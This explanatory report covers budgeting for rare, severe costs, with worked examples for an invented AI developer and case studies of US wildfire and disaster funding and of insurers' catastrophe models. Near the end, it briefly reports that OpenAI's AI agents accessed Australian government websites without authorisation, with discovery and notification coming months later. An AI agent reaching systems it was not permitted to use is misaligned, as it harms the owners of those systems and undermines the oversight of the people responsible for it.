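# Budgeting for rare, severe costs: why historical averages fall short and what AI developers can do instead

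## What a cost baseline is and why rare losses escape it

A cost baseline is the amount a budget starts from before anyone adjusts it for the coming year. Organisations commonly use their own spending from last year, or the average of the last several years. This works well for costs that recur in similar amounts, such as salaries, rent and routine repairs. But it works badly for costs that stay at zero for decades and then arrive all at once, such as those of a factory explosion, a very large data breach or, for an AI developer, an incident serious enough to cause mass lawsuits and a long shutdown. An organisation that budgets for such losses from its own history will usually set aside too little, except in the years after a disaster, when it will set aside too much.

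### How a budget starts from past costs

*A Guide to Designing a Local Budget*, from the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), a US professional body, describes how local governments usually budget. The budget is "incremental" because staff start with last year's and adjust it at the margin as revenues change. It is also "line-item" because they build it from categories of input such as personnel, commodities and contracts. In a 2018 survey of GFOA members, over 80% called their budget line-item and almost half called it incremental. Most respondents had taken part in GFOA's budget awards programme, and GFOA assumes the shares are higher among local governments generally.

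Those figures cover only public bodies, but *Incremental budgeting*, from an IFMA glossary for facility managers, describes the same procedure. It defines the procedure as extrapolation from historical data and notes that it is often called the traditional method. The method has lasted for decent reasons. GFOA credits it with simplicity, easy accountability, predictable allocations and room for changing political priorities, though none of these concerns forecasting rare events.

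When a cost varies widely from year to year, planners can smooth it with a trailing average, the mean of the last several years' costs, recalculated each year. According to *Forecasting wildfire suppression expenditures for the United States Forest Service* (Abt, Prestemon and Gebert, 2008), the agency historically based its annual firefighting budget requests to Congress on a 10-year moving average of what it had spent putting out fires.

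### Frequency, severity and expected annual loss

Risk analysts begin elsewhere. They split a source of loss into its frequency (how often the loss occurs) and its severity (how much it costs when it does), and then combine the two. The expected annual loss is the sum, over all possible losses, of yearly probability times cost:

expected annual loss = Σ (yearly probability × cost)

Different fields use versions of this product. FEMA, the US disaster agency, calculates it for floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards in *Expected Annual Loss* by multiplying exposure, yearly frequency and the historic loss ratio, which is the share of the exposed value that past events destroyed. Banks multiply the probability that a borrower defaults by the amount owed at default and the share of it they will not recover.

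The formula's result is only as accurate as the frequency used. FEMA's *Annualized Frequency* warns that if analysts simply count past events, a small area such as a census tract with no recorded event gets a frequency of zero. Because the formula multiplies its factors, the tract's expected loss is then also zero, even though a tract with no recorded flood may still flood. An organisation makes the same mistake if it budgets nothing for disasters because it has had none.

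The mistake is most expensive when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest cases account for most of the total. One more dented bumper barely changes a motor insurer's claims for the year, but one hurricane can cost an insurer of coastal property more than everything else it pays for in a decade. An average calculated from years without a hurricane would therefore leave out most of the insurer's costs.

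### An invented developer over ten years

Take an invented AI developer. Its ordinary incidents, such as outages and small privacy complaints, cost $2 million a year. Each year also carries a 2% chance of one severe incident costing $500 million, whatever happened the year before. These numbers come from no real company; they make the arithmetic easy. The expected annual loss is

$2 million + 0.02 × $500 million = $12 million.

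Five-sixths of that sum comes from an incident that the developer will meet, on average, once in fifty years.

Now suppose that the finance team does not know the 2% and sets the baseline by a ten-year average. The chance that ten years pass without a severe incident is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. The average is then $2 million. If exactly one severe incident falls within the ten years, the average is (10 × $2 million + $500 million) / 10, or $52 million. The full set of possibilities for the invented developer looks like this:

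| Severe incidents in ten years | Chance | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | $2 million |
| One | 16.7% | $52 million |
| Two | 1.5% | $102 million |
| Three or more | 0.1% | $152 million or more |

The true figure of $12 million appears nowhere in the right-hand column. No ten-year record of this invented developer can produce it.

The baseline also changes over time even though the risk does not. It sits at $2 million until the severe incident, jumps to $52 million, stays there for ten budgets, then returns to $2 million when the incident leaves the ten-year window, assuming no other has occurred. Over fifty years with one severe incident near the middle, the team would draw up forty budgets of $2 million and ten of $52 million. These add up to $600 million, exactly what those fifty years cost, but no single budget matches the average cost of $12 million a year.

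Waiting for more data helps only slowly. The hypothetical developer needs 35 years of records before they are more likely than not to include at least one severe incident. After 50 years, there is a 36% chance that they include none.

### Right on average, usually too low

Even when losses are rare, the ten-year average is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its mean over many repetitions equals the true value. If there were a thousand copies of the invented developer, each with its own ten years of luck, about 817 would have a baseline of $2 million, 167 would have one of $52 million, and 16 would have one of $102 million or more. The mean of all thousand baselines would be $12 million, the true value.

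But a real organisation is only one of the thousand, and it cannot see the other 999. Its average is a sixth of what it should be in four cases out of five, and more than four times what it should be in the fifth. If the risk is stable and its mean is finite, the average is right over many repetitions, but the typical organisation's average is too low.

The gap comes from skew, and it also appears with events more likely than 2% a year. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give an example in which 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a distribution where the critical event has a 10% chance. The expected count is two, but 285 people see the event exactly twice, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. The researchers found a stronger form of this pattern in an experiment. Fifty students sampled gambles by clicking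 buttons, as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for money. They stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem. Across problems whose rare outcomes had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, 78% of respondents saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In one problem, where a button paid 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, 18 of 25 students never saw the 32. How often people see a rare outcome depends on how few draws they take and hardly at all on who they are, so this part of the result should also apply to a finance department, even though the participants were students playing for small sums.

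A historical average can also understate the true mean when a loss occurs every year and only its size varies. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) gives the share of losses that fall below the true mean under several standard models. For a lognormal model, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, the share is 69% when the standard deviation of that logarithm is 1 and 84% when it is 2. For the power law behind the "80/20" rule, it is above 90%. (For the invented developer it is 98%, since every year without a severe incident costs less than $12 million.) *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that a sample average becomes informative in such cases only with orders of magnitude more data than people usually have.

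It can be very hard to tell from the historical record alone how far its average falls below the true mean. *Regression to the Tail* (2020), a study of cost overruns at the Olympic Games, found that the Games in its sample cost 2.72 times their budget on average. The study then fitted models to the same data and calculated the true mean that each implied. The lognormal model gave 2.69, almost the same as the sample average, while two versions of the Pareto distribution, a common power law, gave 3.59 and 8.46. The historical average might therefore be about right or less than a third of the true mean, depending on the shape of the tail, about which a few dozen Games provide only limited evidence.

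The condition that the mean be finite also matters. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, discuss models in which very large losses are likely enough that the expected loss is infinite. The law of large numbers, by which an average approaches the true mean as observations accumulate, then fails, so a longer record does not bring the average closer to any finite value. Chen and Wang grant that the world contains a finite amount of money, but they answer that such models often fit the data better, and they list studies that found tails this heavy in cyber losses, among others. Capping the losses in the model restores a finite mean, but that mean may vary with the cap.

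Two other faults can make a historical average too low, and both are often confused with this one. One is a growing risk. Abt and colleagues report that the Forest Service's moving average left it short of firefighting money nearly every year since the mid-1990s, because an average of past years lags behind rising costs. The other is a rule that excludes large losses as exceptional. If the invented developer's finance team struck out the $500 million, all thousand copies would have a baseline of $2 million and the estimate would be statistically biased. A trend adjustment can correct a lagging average, and a better rule can restore the excluded losses. Neither fix helps the invented developer after ten quiet years, when its costs show no trend and the team has excluded nothing.

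### Why the correct figure still cannot pay for a severe year

Suppose now that the invented developer somehow learns the true probabilities and budgets $12 million. No year actually costs that amount. A quiet year costs $2 million, which leaves $10 million unspent, and a severe year costs $502 million, which leaves the developer $490 million short.

Bank capital rules address this problem by treating expected losses separately from the peaks above them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the distinction. Some of a bank's many borrowers always default, so the bank can treat the expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through prices and provisions. Peak losses do not occur every year but can be very large, and the market will not support prices high enough to cover them all, so the bank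 also needs capital. Basel II requires enough capital that losses have only a small, fixed probability of exceeding it. The rules do not require capital for the worst case, in which a bank loses every loan in one year, because holding capital against something so unlikely would be inefficient.

The hypothetical developer is worse placed than a bank because it lacks the many small exposures that make a bank's expected loss visible each year. Nearly all of its cost would come from rare, severe incidents. Saving up for an incident would also be difficult. If the developer saved the unspent $10 million from every quiet year, it would need fifty years to cover a $500 million incident, ignoring interest, and there is a 64% chance that such an incident would happen within that time.

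An organization needs another way to pay for losses its cost baseline misses, such as a reserve. A budget line is permission to spend a set amount on a given purpose in a given year, while a reserve is money or credit kept available for losses that may not occur that year. US wildfire funding now has both. *US Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (2026), from Taxpayers for Common Sense, explains that federal agencies may draw on a separate reserve fund for emergency firefighting only after they have exhausted their regular suppression money. Congress must also keep the regular line at or above a fixed minimum, $1.011 billion for the Forest Service, so it cannot let the reserve replace the budget.

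An accounting provision is a liability that a firm enters in its accounts. Under the international standard, summarised in the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, a firm recognises a provision only if it will probably have to pay. The board that writes the standard proposed amendments in November 2024 and is still redeliberating them (IASB, 2026). Under similar US rules, set out in Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a firm must record a loss when it has probably already incurred it and can reasonably estimate the amount. The original text of the US rule, excerpted in PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), does not allow a firm to record damages from an accident that happens after the date of the accounts. A firm therefore cannot record a provision for a 2% chance of an incident next year, because the incident is not probable and has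 not happened yet.

Even when a loss qualifies to be recorded, recording it sets no cash aside. According to the US standard, as quoted by Deloitte, an accrual (the US term for recording the loss) "provides no financial protection that is not available in the absence of accrual". Accountants sometimes call these entries "reserves", which can confuse people, and Deloitte tells firms to stop using the term. A manager who hears that the company has "reserved" for an incident should ask whether it has set money aside or only recorded the loss on its balance sheet.

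Insurance does protect, because another company agrees to bear the loss in exchange for a premium. A budget line can also handle the premium, which comes due every year in a known amount. But the premium will exceed the expected loss. An insurer that fully covered the invented developer's severe incident would expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year, and it would have to charge more than that because it has running costs and must hold capital for the year the $500 million claim arrives.

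## Choosing a baseline method, and how averages have performed

However an organisation pays for its severe years, it still has to choose a starting figure for its yearly budget. Of the six main methods for doing this, five use past costs and the sixth uses a list of events that could happen.

### Six methods applied to the invented developer

The simplest method is to take last year's cost from the accounts and add a chosen percentage. Anyone can check the result. With a 5% increase, the invented developer would budget $2.1 million after a quiet year and $527.1 million after a severe one.

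A trailing average is steadier, because a single year makes up only a tenth of a ten-year figure. It also leaves the parties little to argue about once they have agreed on the length of the window and which costs count, and nobody can raise the figure by giving a frightening account of next year. But a fixed formula shuts out good evidence too, so a fire chief with sound reasons to expect a bad season cannot raise the figure either. *Wildfire Suppression Spending* (Hoover and Lindsay, 2017), a US Congressional Research Service report, traces the Forest Service's ten-year average to a 1990s agreement between the House and Senate budget committees, the Congressional Budget Office and the White House budget office.

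Some planners drop the highest and lowest years before averaging. This protects the figure against bookkeeping errors and freak years, and it works well if those years carry no information about the future. With rare, severe losses, however, the highest year carries most of the information. The invented developer's trimmed ten-year average stays at $2 million whenever the ten years contain no severe incident or only one. The chance of that is

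0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 0.817 + 0.167 = 0.984,

or about 98%. Trimming also introduces a bias that the plain average does not have. Over many copies of the invented developer, the mean of the trimmed average would be about $3 million, a quarter of the true $12 million.

A trend forecast fits a line through past costs and extends it to next year. If costs rise steadily, this removes the shortfall that an average would leave. Forecasters can also add outside measurements, such as drought indices for wildfire. But one extreme year near either end of the window can change the forecast drastically. If the invented developer's only severe incident in ten years fell in the latest year, a straight line would give $202 million for next year, but if it fell in the earliest, the line would give minus $98 million.

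Another method leaves out every loss above some threshold and averages the rest. For the hypothetical developer, this average would always be $2 million. The remaining costs are fairly stable, and planners can discuss the large losses separately. The method is sound only if someone does plan for those large losses.

The last method is simulation. Analysts list the events that could happen, give each a frequency and a severity, and use a computer to simulate thousands of years. The mean of those years estimates the expected annual loss, and the worst of them indicate how bad a year could get. If analysts at the invented developer used the correct 2%, 10,000 simulated years would usually give a mean within $1.4 million of the true $12 million. Simulation is the only one of the six methods that can include a loss the organisation has never suffered.

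However, the simulation's accuracy depends on its inputs. With a frequency of 1%, the same simulation would give about $7 million, and with 4% about $22 million. Simulation is also the easiest method to manipulate, since a manager who wants a smaller budget need only argue for a lower frequency, and a short record will rarely contain enough data to refute the claim.

For the invented developer, the six methods give the following baselines. The right-hand column assumes nine quiet years before the severe one.

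| Method | After ten quiet years | Just after a severe year |
|---|---|---|
| Last year plus 5% | $2.1 million | $527.1 million |
| Ten-year trailing average | $2 million | $52 million |
| Ten-year average without highest and lowest years | $2 million | $2 million |
| Straight-line trend over ten years | $2 million | $202 million |
| Average excluding catastrophes | $2 million | $2 million |
| Simulation with the correct 2% | $12 million | $12 million |

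An organisation can combine methods. It could use an average for ordinary incidents, because ten years of records contain plenty of them, and a simulation for severe ones.

### How far an average lags behind growing costs

Rare losses are one reason an average comes out too low. Growth is another, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that costs multiply by the same factor *g* every year, and that next year's expected cost is *C*. The latest year then cost *C*/*g*, the year before it *C*/*g*², and so on. An average over *n* years therefore covers this share of next year's cost:

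share covered = (1/*n*) × (1/*g* + 1/*g*² + … + 1/*g*ⁿ) = (1 − *g*⁻ⁿ) / (*n* × (*g* − 1))

If costs double every year, a three-year average covers (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) / 3, or 29%. If they grow by 7% a year, a ten-year average covers 70%. Other combinations look like this:

| Yearly growth | Three-year average | Five-year average | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 7% | 87% | 82% | 70% |
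| 20% | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| 100% | 29% | 19% | 10% |

These shares assume that the window runs up to the year before the budget year. Governments often have to finish their requests before that year ends. *Federal Wildfire Management* (Hoover 2020) reports that, for FY2018, the US agencies that fight wildfires averaged their costs from FY2007 to FY2016, which left out FY2017. (Federal fiscal years end in September.) Each missing year divides the share by *g* again. At 7% growth, one missing year lowers the ten-year figure from 70% to 66%.

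A shorter window reduces lag but handles rare losses even worse. A three-year window would contain none of the invented developer's severe incidents 94% of the time, compared with 82% for a ten-year window, and a single severe incident would push the three-year average to $169 million. It is better to keep the long window and scale old costs up to today's level before averaging, which insurance actuaries call trending. If costs have grown by 7% a year, a planner multiplies a cost from five years ago by 1.07⁵, or about 1.4. Trending removes the lag as long as the growth rate holds, and the long window keeps the few severe years in the record.

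### US wildfire suppression: an average that lagged

The Forest Service used a ten-year average for decades. Abt and colleagues describe how this worked for the FY2007 budget, which the agency began preparing in June 2005. Because the 2005 season had not ended, the agency averaged the years FY1995 to FY2004, so the request was in effect a forecast three years ahead.

The table below uses Hoover and Lindsay's figures for firefighting, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. "Spending" means obligations, the amounts the agency committed to pay. The gap is spending minus the average.

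| Fiscal year | Ten-year average | Spending | Gap | Moved from other programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 911 | 1,459 | +548 | 274 |
| 2009 | 994 | 1,018 | +24 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1,129 | 898 | −231 | 0 |
| 2011 | 886 | 1,414 | +528 | 0 |
| 2012 | 855 | 1,437 | +582 | 440 |
| 2013 | 931 | 1,357 | +426 | 505 |
| 2014 | 996 | 1,196 | +201 | 0 |
| 2015 | 1,012 | 1,713 | +701 | 700 |
| 2016 | 1,126 | 1,876 | +749 | 0 |

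The average was too low in eight of the nine years. Over the whole period, the Forest Service spent $12.37 billion, 40% more than the averages' total of $8.84 billion. The early gaps may be somewhat too small, because the agency later moved some costs to another budget line and adjusted its past spending to match.

Growth alone could produce a gap of this size. The averages covered 71% of spending, and the lag formula, with one missing year, gives the same figure for steady growth of about 5.5% a year above inflation. That does not prove that lag was the only cause. Still, wildfire costs are quite unlike the invented developer's, since every year brings some expensive fires. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *The Rising Cost of Fire Operations*, published in 2015, 1–2% of fires account for 30% or more of annual costs. But these large fires happen often enough to show up in any ten-year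 record.

The Department of the Interior, which fights fires on its own lands, used the same formula with much better results. Its spending exceeded the average in only four of the same nine years, and its total spending was about 4% below the total of the averages. A ten-year average can therefore work for firefighting, but it failed at the agency whose costs had risen above their past levels.

#### Where the missing money came from

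The Forest Service had to keep fighting fires even if its budget ran out in August, so Congress allowed it to take money from its other programmes, a practice known as fire borrowing. For years this did little harm because, as Hoover and Lindsay explain, the agency borrowed mainly from a fund that timber buyers paid into for replanting. The fund often held about $500 million, enough to cover an emergency without disrupting a season's tree planting. Timber sales then fell while fire costs rose. After FY2000, the agency had to take money from programmes that needed it that year, such as land purchases, recreation and wildlife management.

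The U.S. Forest Service reported that it sometimes had to take the money from restoration projects that make future fires less likely or less severe. Congress usually repaid the transfers later, but the money is less useful to a crew that has already missed the season for its work. Hoover and Lindsay report that $424 million borrowed between FY2002 and FY2008 had never been repaid.

Even when the average caught up with costs, other programmes lost funding, because firefighting money came out of a limited agency budget. Between FY2014 and FY2015, the suppression budget grew by $115 million and non-fire programmes lost the same amount. Fire's share of the agency's budget rose from 16% in 1995 to more than half in 2015. The agency published these figures while it was seeking a different funding arrangement, so it had reason to stress the damage, but the budget shares come from its appropriations.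 A perfect forecast would have prevented the mid-season transfers, but under the same overall budget the agency would have had to take the money from other programmes at the start of the year.

Congress also made up shortfalls with supplemental appropriations, which are funds beyond the regular yearly budget. Hoover counts such funds for wildfire in seven of the ten years from FY2011 to FY2020. Because the need arose so often, a budget could have included most of this money from the start.

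#### Could better forecasts have replaced the average?

Forest Service researchers tested alternatives to the average while the shortfalls were building up. In 2008, Abt and colleagues compared it with models that used only past costs and a time trend. For FY1991 to FY2005, they calculated the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. For forecasts two years ahead, the error was $346 million for the new models and $376 million for the average. For three years ahead, it was $337 million for the new models and $413 million for the average. With only fifteen years to compare, none of these differences was statistically significant.

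Models with more information did better. Abt, Prestemon and Gebert (2009), in *Wildfire Suppression Cost Forecasts for the US Forest Service*, added drought indices and measurements of ocean temperature and pressure, which influence fire-season weather. They fitted separate equations for different regions and summed the results. The typical error fell by 60% one year ahead, from $369 million to $145 million, by 40% two years ahead and by 35% three years ahead. Prestemon, Abt and Gebert (2008), in *Suppression cost forecasts in advance of wildfire seasons*, had also reported a reduction of about 60% for the coming season.

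The test gave the models data that a real budget forecast would not have had. To forecast 1999, for example, the researchers fitted their equations to all other years up to 2007, while the ten-year average used only earlier years. The researchers did make one true forecast in November 2007, for the fiscal year that had just begun. Together with the agency's own estimate of other fire expenses, it came to $1.447 billion, and the actual figure was $1.459 billion. This is very close, but it is one case, and the agency needed its number more than two years earlier. Uncertainty was very large three years ahead, with a 95% interval for FY2010 of $478 million to $3.03 billion in 2004 dollars.

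Later experience was less encouraging. A 2009 law required the agencies to publish forecasts based on the best available science, and they adopted models of this type. Hoover and Lindsay found that Forest Service spending exceeded the middle forecast in five of the six years from FY2011 to FY2016. It exceeded the upper end of the 90% range in three of those years, whereas it would exceed the upper end of a well-calibrated range about once in twenty years. The newer models may still have beaten the average, but their ranges were too narrow and their forecasts too low.

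The 2009 law did not require the agencies to base their requests on the forecasts, and they kept using the average. There is a reasonable case for that choice. The 2009 study acknowledges that the average is familiar, transparent and easy to explain, and that nobody knew how Congress would handle requests that jumped from year to year. The 2008 study compared the two methods' two-year-ahead forecasts over fifteen years. Their absolute errors totaled almost the same amount, $4.42 billion for the time-series model and $4.43 billion for the average, but requests based on the model changed about twice as much from one year to the next.

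The two methods differed in the direction of their errors. The study's results imply that about $3.8 billion of the average's $4.4 billion in errors were shortfalls. The time-series model is the better choice if a dollar of shortfall does twice as much harm as a dollar of excess, but the average is better if an excess or an unstable budget does more harm.

The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing a budget from a probabilistic forecast. If each dollar of shortfall does *a* dollars of harm and each dollar of excess does *b*, the least harmful budget is the amount that costs will exceed with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). When Abt and colleagues made shortfalls twice as harmful in their simulation, the best request had a 36% chance of being too small, close to the one-third that the rule gives.

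For the invented developer, this rule produces a budget of $2 million unless a dollar of shortfall does more than 49 times the harm of a dollar of excess, in which case it produces $502 million. It never produces $12 million. A yearly budget line has no sensible middle setting for a loss this rare, so a planner who fears a shortfall needs a source of money outside the yearly budget.

#### Two reserve funds

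Congress tried two such sources. The first, the FLAME account, began in FY2010 as a reserve for large fires and for years when the regular money ran out. For several years, Congress split the same ten-year average between the regular line (about 70%) and the reserve (30%) without adding to the total, which left the Forest Service as short of money as before. From FY2011 to FY2017, the agency emptied the reserve in every year except FY2016 and had to borrow from other programmes in four of the seven years.

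The second and current reserve, available since FY2020, does add money. Congress must fund the regular lines at no less than the agencies' ten-year averages for FY2015. Above that, the law allows a reserve of up to $2.25 billion in FY2020, rising by $100 million a year to $2.95 billion in FY2027. Congress has provided the maximum every year. In FY2026, the regular lines came to $1.395 billion and the reserve to $2.85 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund* (2026).

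The reserve is now more than twice the size of the budget it backs up. In FY2025, the Forest Service's regular budget was still at its $1.011 billion minimum, while its reserve was $2.39 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for Wildfire Management* (2025). The average now serves mainly as a legal condition for using the reserve, which is exempt from normal spending limits. Taxpayers for Common Sense wants Congress to update the regular amount with more recent costs.

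The same group considers it too early to tell whether the reserve has ended fire borrowing, because the Forest Service can still move money and the agencies have not consistently published how much they draw. The arrangement may also change soon, since the authority for the reserve expires in FY2027, which began in October 2026. The administration has proposed moving all federal firefighting into a new agency within the Interior Department. Taxpayers for Common Sense reported in June 2026 that Congress left that proposal out of its FY2026 appropriations and asked for a feasibility study instead.

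Suppression costs may rise more slowly than they have in the past. A middle estimate from the U.S. Forest Service projects that they will rise 42% to $3.9 billion by 2050, or less than 2% a year, though some of the agency's estimates put the increase at 84%. Under the middle estimate, a ten-year average would cover about 90% of the next year's expected cost. The average's lag behind rising costs would then matter less than it did in the 2010s, but a bad season could still cost far more than the average.

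### The Disaster Relief Fund: an average that leaves out catastrophes

FEMA uses a different method for its Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for most federal help immediately after hurricanes, floods and other disasters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* (2025) describes how FEMA calculates its yearly request for major disasters. For events that cost the fund less than $500 million each, FEMA averages its obligations over the last ten completed fiscal years. For larger past events, which it calls catastrophic, it adds up estimates from the affected states. The costs of these past catastrophes made up 89% of the calculated need for FY2025.

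FEMA's request includes almost nothing for catastrophes that have not yet happened. FEMA does not try to predict how many there will be or what they will cost. In recent years it has added $2 billion for their immediate costs, and it states in the request that anything more will require supplemental money. The request also leaves out new catastrophes in the months before the fiscal year, because FEMA finishes its data in December, about nine months before the year starts. Most of the hurricane and wildfire seasons fall in between.

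This practice dates back to at least the 1980s, when catastrophic events were rarer. FEMA tracked three new ones from FY2013 to FY2016 and twelve from FY2021 to FY2024. If catastrophes occurred independently at the later rate of three a year, only about one year in twenty would pass without any. The invented developer would be right to expect no severe incident in a given year, because 98% of years have none, but for FEMA a year without a catastrophe is now the exception. In FY2024, four catastrophes that the request had not included added more than $4.4 billion to the fund's obligations.

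Supplemental money has always filled the gap. Painter (2024), in *The Disaster Relief Fund*, reports that it has made up most of the fund's appropriations since 1948. This works if Congress acts before the fund runs low. When Congress is late, FEMA imposes "immediate needs funding," paying for lifesaving and other urgent work while postponing rebuilding and mitigation projects.

The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026) lists such restrictions in every year from 2003 to 2006 and from 2009 to 2011, and again in 2017. At the start of each fiscal year since 2023, FEMA has projected that the fund would not last the year. On 29 August 2023, with $3.4 billion left and several disasters under way, it imposed restrictions without the ten days' notice it had planned to give. The restrictions pushed about $8 billion of recovery and mitigation work into the next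 fiscal year. FEMA imposed them again on 7 August 2024, delaying roughly another $9.5 billion of work over 55 days. FEMA still had to pay for the postponed work, so each shortfall increased the next year's need.

FY2025 began in the same way. In November 2024, after hurricanes Helene and Milton, FEMA projected that its money for major disasters would run out in January. Congress then added $29 billion, and by March FEMA expected to run out in June. The fund lasted the year, partly because FEMA moved more than $10 billion of obligations, mostly for COVID-19, into FY2026. FEMA also recovered about $8.2 billion from earlier commitments, twice what it had originally expected.

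In February 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, announced new restrictions to preserve the fund's balance because Congress had let regular appropriations lapse. The fund held about $9.3 billion at the start of the month, far more than in August 2023.

The fund would have had difficulties from FY2022 to FY2025 even if its formula had included new catastrophes. COVID-19 made up 45% of the fund's obligations for major disasters from FY2022 to FY2024, and FEMA found those costs hard to project even though the pandemic had already happened. For FY2025, FEMA calculated that the fund needed almost $29 billion, but the administration requested only $23.7 billion to fit within a special allowance for disaster relief. But excluding new catastrophes left the fund little room to absorb any other error.

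### The case for paying afterwards

One can defend FEMA's method as a deliberate choice. FEMA states in its request that new catastrophes will need extra money, so Congress can tell that the baseline is not a full forecast. A government that can borrow quickly has little need to hold cash for a disaster that may not come this year, and it can use the money elsewhere in the meantime. Congress will also know much more about the damage after the event than before it. If it set aside $20 billion in advance, that might turn out to be the wrong amount.

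Abt and colleagues raise a similar possibility for wildfire. They suggest that the agency and Congress may have kept the ten-year average because one or both considered excessive or unstable budgets worse than shortfalls. They add that supplemental requests can avoid some of the harm from moving money late in the year. On this view, a low baseline and a later top-up are parts of a single system and should be judged together.

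The argument depends on the top-up arriving in time and in full. In the Forest Service's case, it often came after the fire season, and some of it never came. In FEMA's case, the delays in 2023 and 2024 held up more than $17 billion of work. Paying afterwards can also weaken the reasons to control costs. Hoover and Lindsay report a complaint that open-ended permission to borrow from other programmes gave the agencies little incentive to manage what they spent on fires. (Congress has its own incentive to prefer emergency money, which can fall outside its spending limits.)

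The defence of paying afterwards is much weaker for a private organisation. The US government can still borrow after a hurricane because the hurricane destroys only a small part of its tax base. If the hypothetical developer suffered its $500 million incident, customers might leave and lenders might doubt its future just when it needed the money. A firm can reasonably choose to pay afterwards only if it has arranged credit beforehand, on terms that the incident will not cancel.

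### How insurers moved from averages to catastrophe models

Insurers face the same problem but have no legislature to cover a shortfall. Until the early 1990s, many US insurers priced hurricane coverage largely from averages of past losses. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew crossed south Florida and caused insured losses of about $15 billion, more than any earlier US disaster, and several insurers failed. The averages had been too low because the decades before Andrew had brought few severe hurricanes to the most heavily built-up parts of Florida, and because far more property stood in Andrew's path than in the paths of older storms.

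A few firms already sold computer models of catastrophe losses, and after Andrew insurers began to rely on them. A catastrophe model is a detailed version of the simulation method. It works in four steps:

1. Modellers build a catalogue of thousands of possible storms, using weather science as well as past cases, and give each storm a yearly frequency.
2. For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured building.
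3. It then estimates how much of each building's value a wind of that speed would destroy, given how the building was constructed.
4. It applies the terms of each policy, such as deductibles and limits, to find what the insurer would owe.

The results give the insurer's expected annual loss, and ranking the simulated years by cost shows how likely the insurer is to lose more than any given amount. The model uses today's buildings, so its estimates reflect growth in property. It also includes storms that have never struck. Its main weakness is in estimating how often the worst events happen, because modellers, too, have little data on them. Two reputable models can give quite different losses for the same set of houses.

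Regulators have not always accepted replacing a simple record of past losses with a complicated model. Florida created a commission in 1995 to review the hurricane models that insurers use to justify their rates. California kept averages for much longer, requiring home insurers to base the wildfire part of their rates on at least 20 years of past catastrophe losses. After the destructive fires of 2017 and 2018, insurers argued that such an average was too low for current risks, and several stopped selling new policies in the state.

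In December 2024, California changed the rule to let insurers use wildfire catastrophe models that the state has reviewed. In return, insurers must commit to covering more homes in areas with high wildfire risk. Consumer advocates objected that rates would rise and that the public could not inspect the workings of privately owned models. The second objection has some merit, because any policyholder can recompute a 20-year average, while a model's result depends on hundreds of assumptions that its owner chose. The state's review is meant to check those assumptions, and how well it does so will depend on how much the reviewers can see and how willing they are to reject a model.

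## Building a loss record when the organisation's own history is short

Hurricane modellers can draw on more than a century of storm records, but an AI developer that wants to simulate its own bad years may have only five years of accounts, with no severe incident in them. It can still build a loss record, which is a list of incidents with their dates and full costs. To do this, it must record its own incidents more completely than ordinary accounts do and add other organisations' losses.

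### The kinds of cost an incident causes

Accountants sort spending by supplier and department, so the cost of a single incident ends up scattered across the books. A planner can recover it by keeping a fixed list of cost types and looking for each one after every incident. For an AI developer, the list might look like this:

| Kind of cost | Examples | Where it usually ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Searching logs, outside security firms, computing power | Supplier invoices and the research computing budget |
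| Repair | Rebuilding systems, replacing passwords and keys | Engineering budget |
| Notices and help | Letters to those affected, support staff, free services | Legal and customer-service budgets |
| Legal claims | Lawyers, settlements, damages, fines | Legal budget, often years later |
| Interrupted business | Refunds, lost sales, delayed products | Mostly invisible, as revenue that never arrived |
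| Diverted work | Engineers moved to security, paused training | Payroll and computing budgets, which stay the same |
| Later effects | Dearer insurance and credit, lost customers | Spread over several years |

Diverted work is easy to miss because it produces no invoice. Suppose the invented developer has an outage. It pays lawyers and a security firm $150,000 and moves twelve engineers onto repairs for three weeks, at $10,000 per engineer per week. The engineers' time comes to $360,000, so the incident cost $510,000, but a search of the invoices would find only $150,000. (These figures are invented too.)

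The developer would have paid the engineers anyway, so a treasurer working out how much cash an incident requires should use the $150,000. But the developer also lost three weeks of the work it was paying for, so someone deciding how much to spend on preventing outages should use the $510,000. The record should therefore list extra cash and displaced work in separate columns.

Spending after an incident also tends to mix repairs with improvements. Under the Basel Committee's rules, banks' operational losses (those from failed systems, human error, fraud and similar causes) include the cost of restoring a system to its earlier state but not the cost of upgrades. An AI developer can follow the same rule. Otherwise, its recorded losses may include a security programme it had long planned to buy.

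### What to record about each incident

Each entry needs at least the dates when the incident happened, when someone discovered it and when each cost arose. These can be far apart. In *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, Zahn describes how OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out many steps on their own) accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026. OpenAI's reviewers found the activity in mid-August, and the company notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. If OpenAI had closed its record for June at the end of July, the record would have left out this incident.

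The planner should enter the full cost of each loss and list any insurance payment separately, so that cost is still on record if the insurer later withdraws its cover. Keeping old estimates alongside new ones also helps the planner see how much the first estimate of a loss usually grows.

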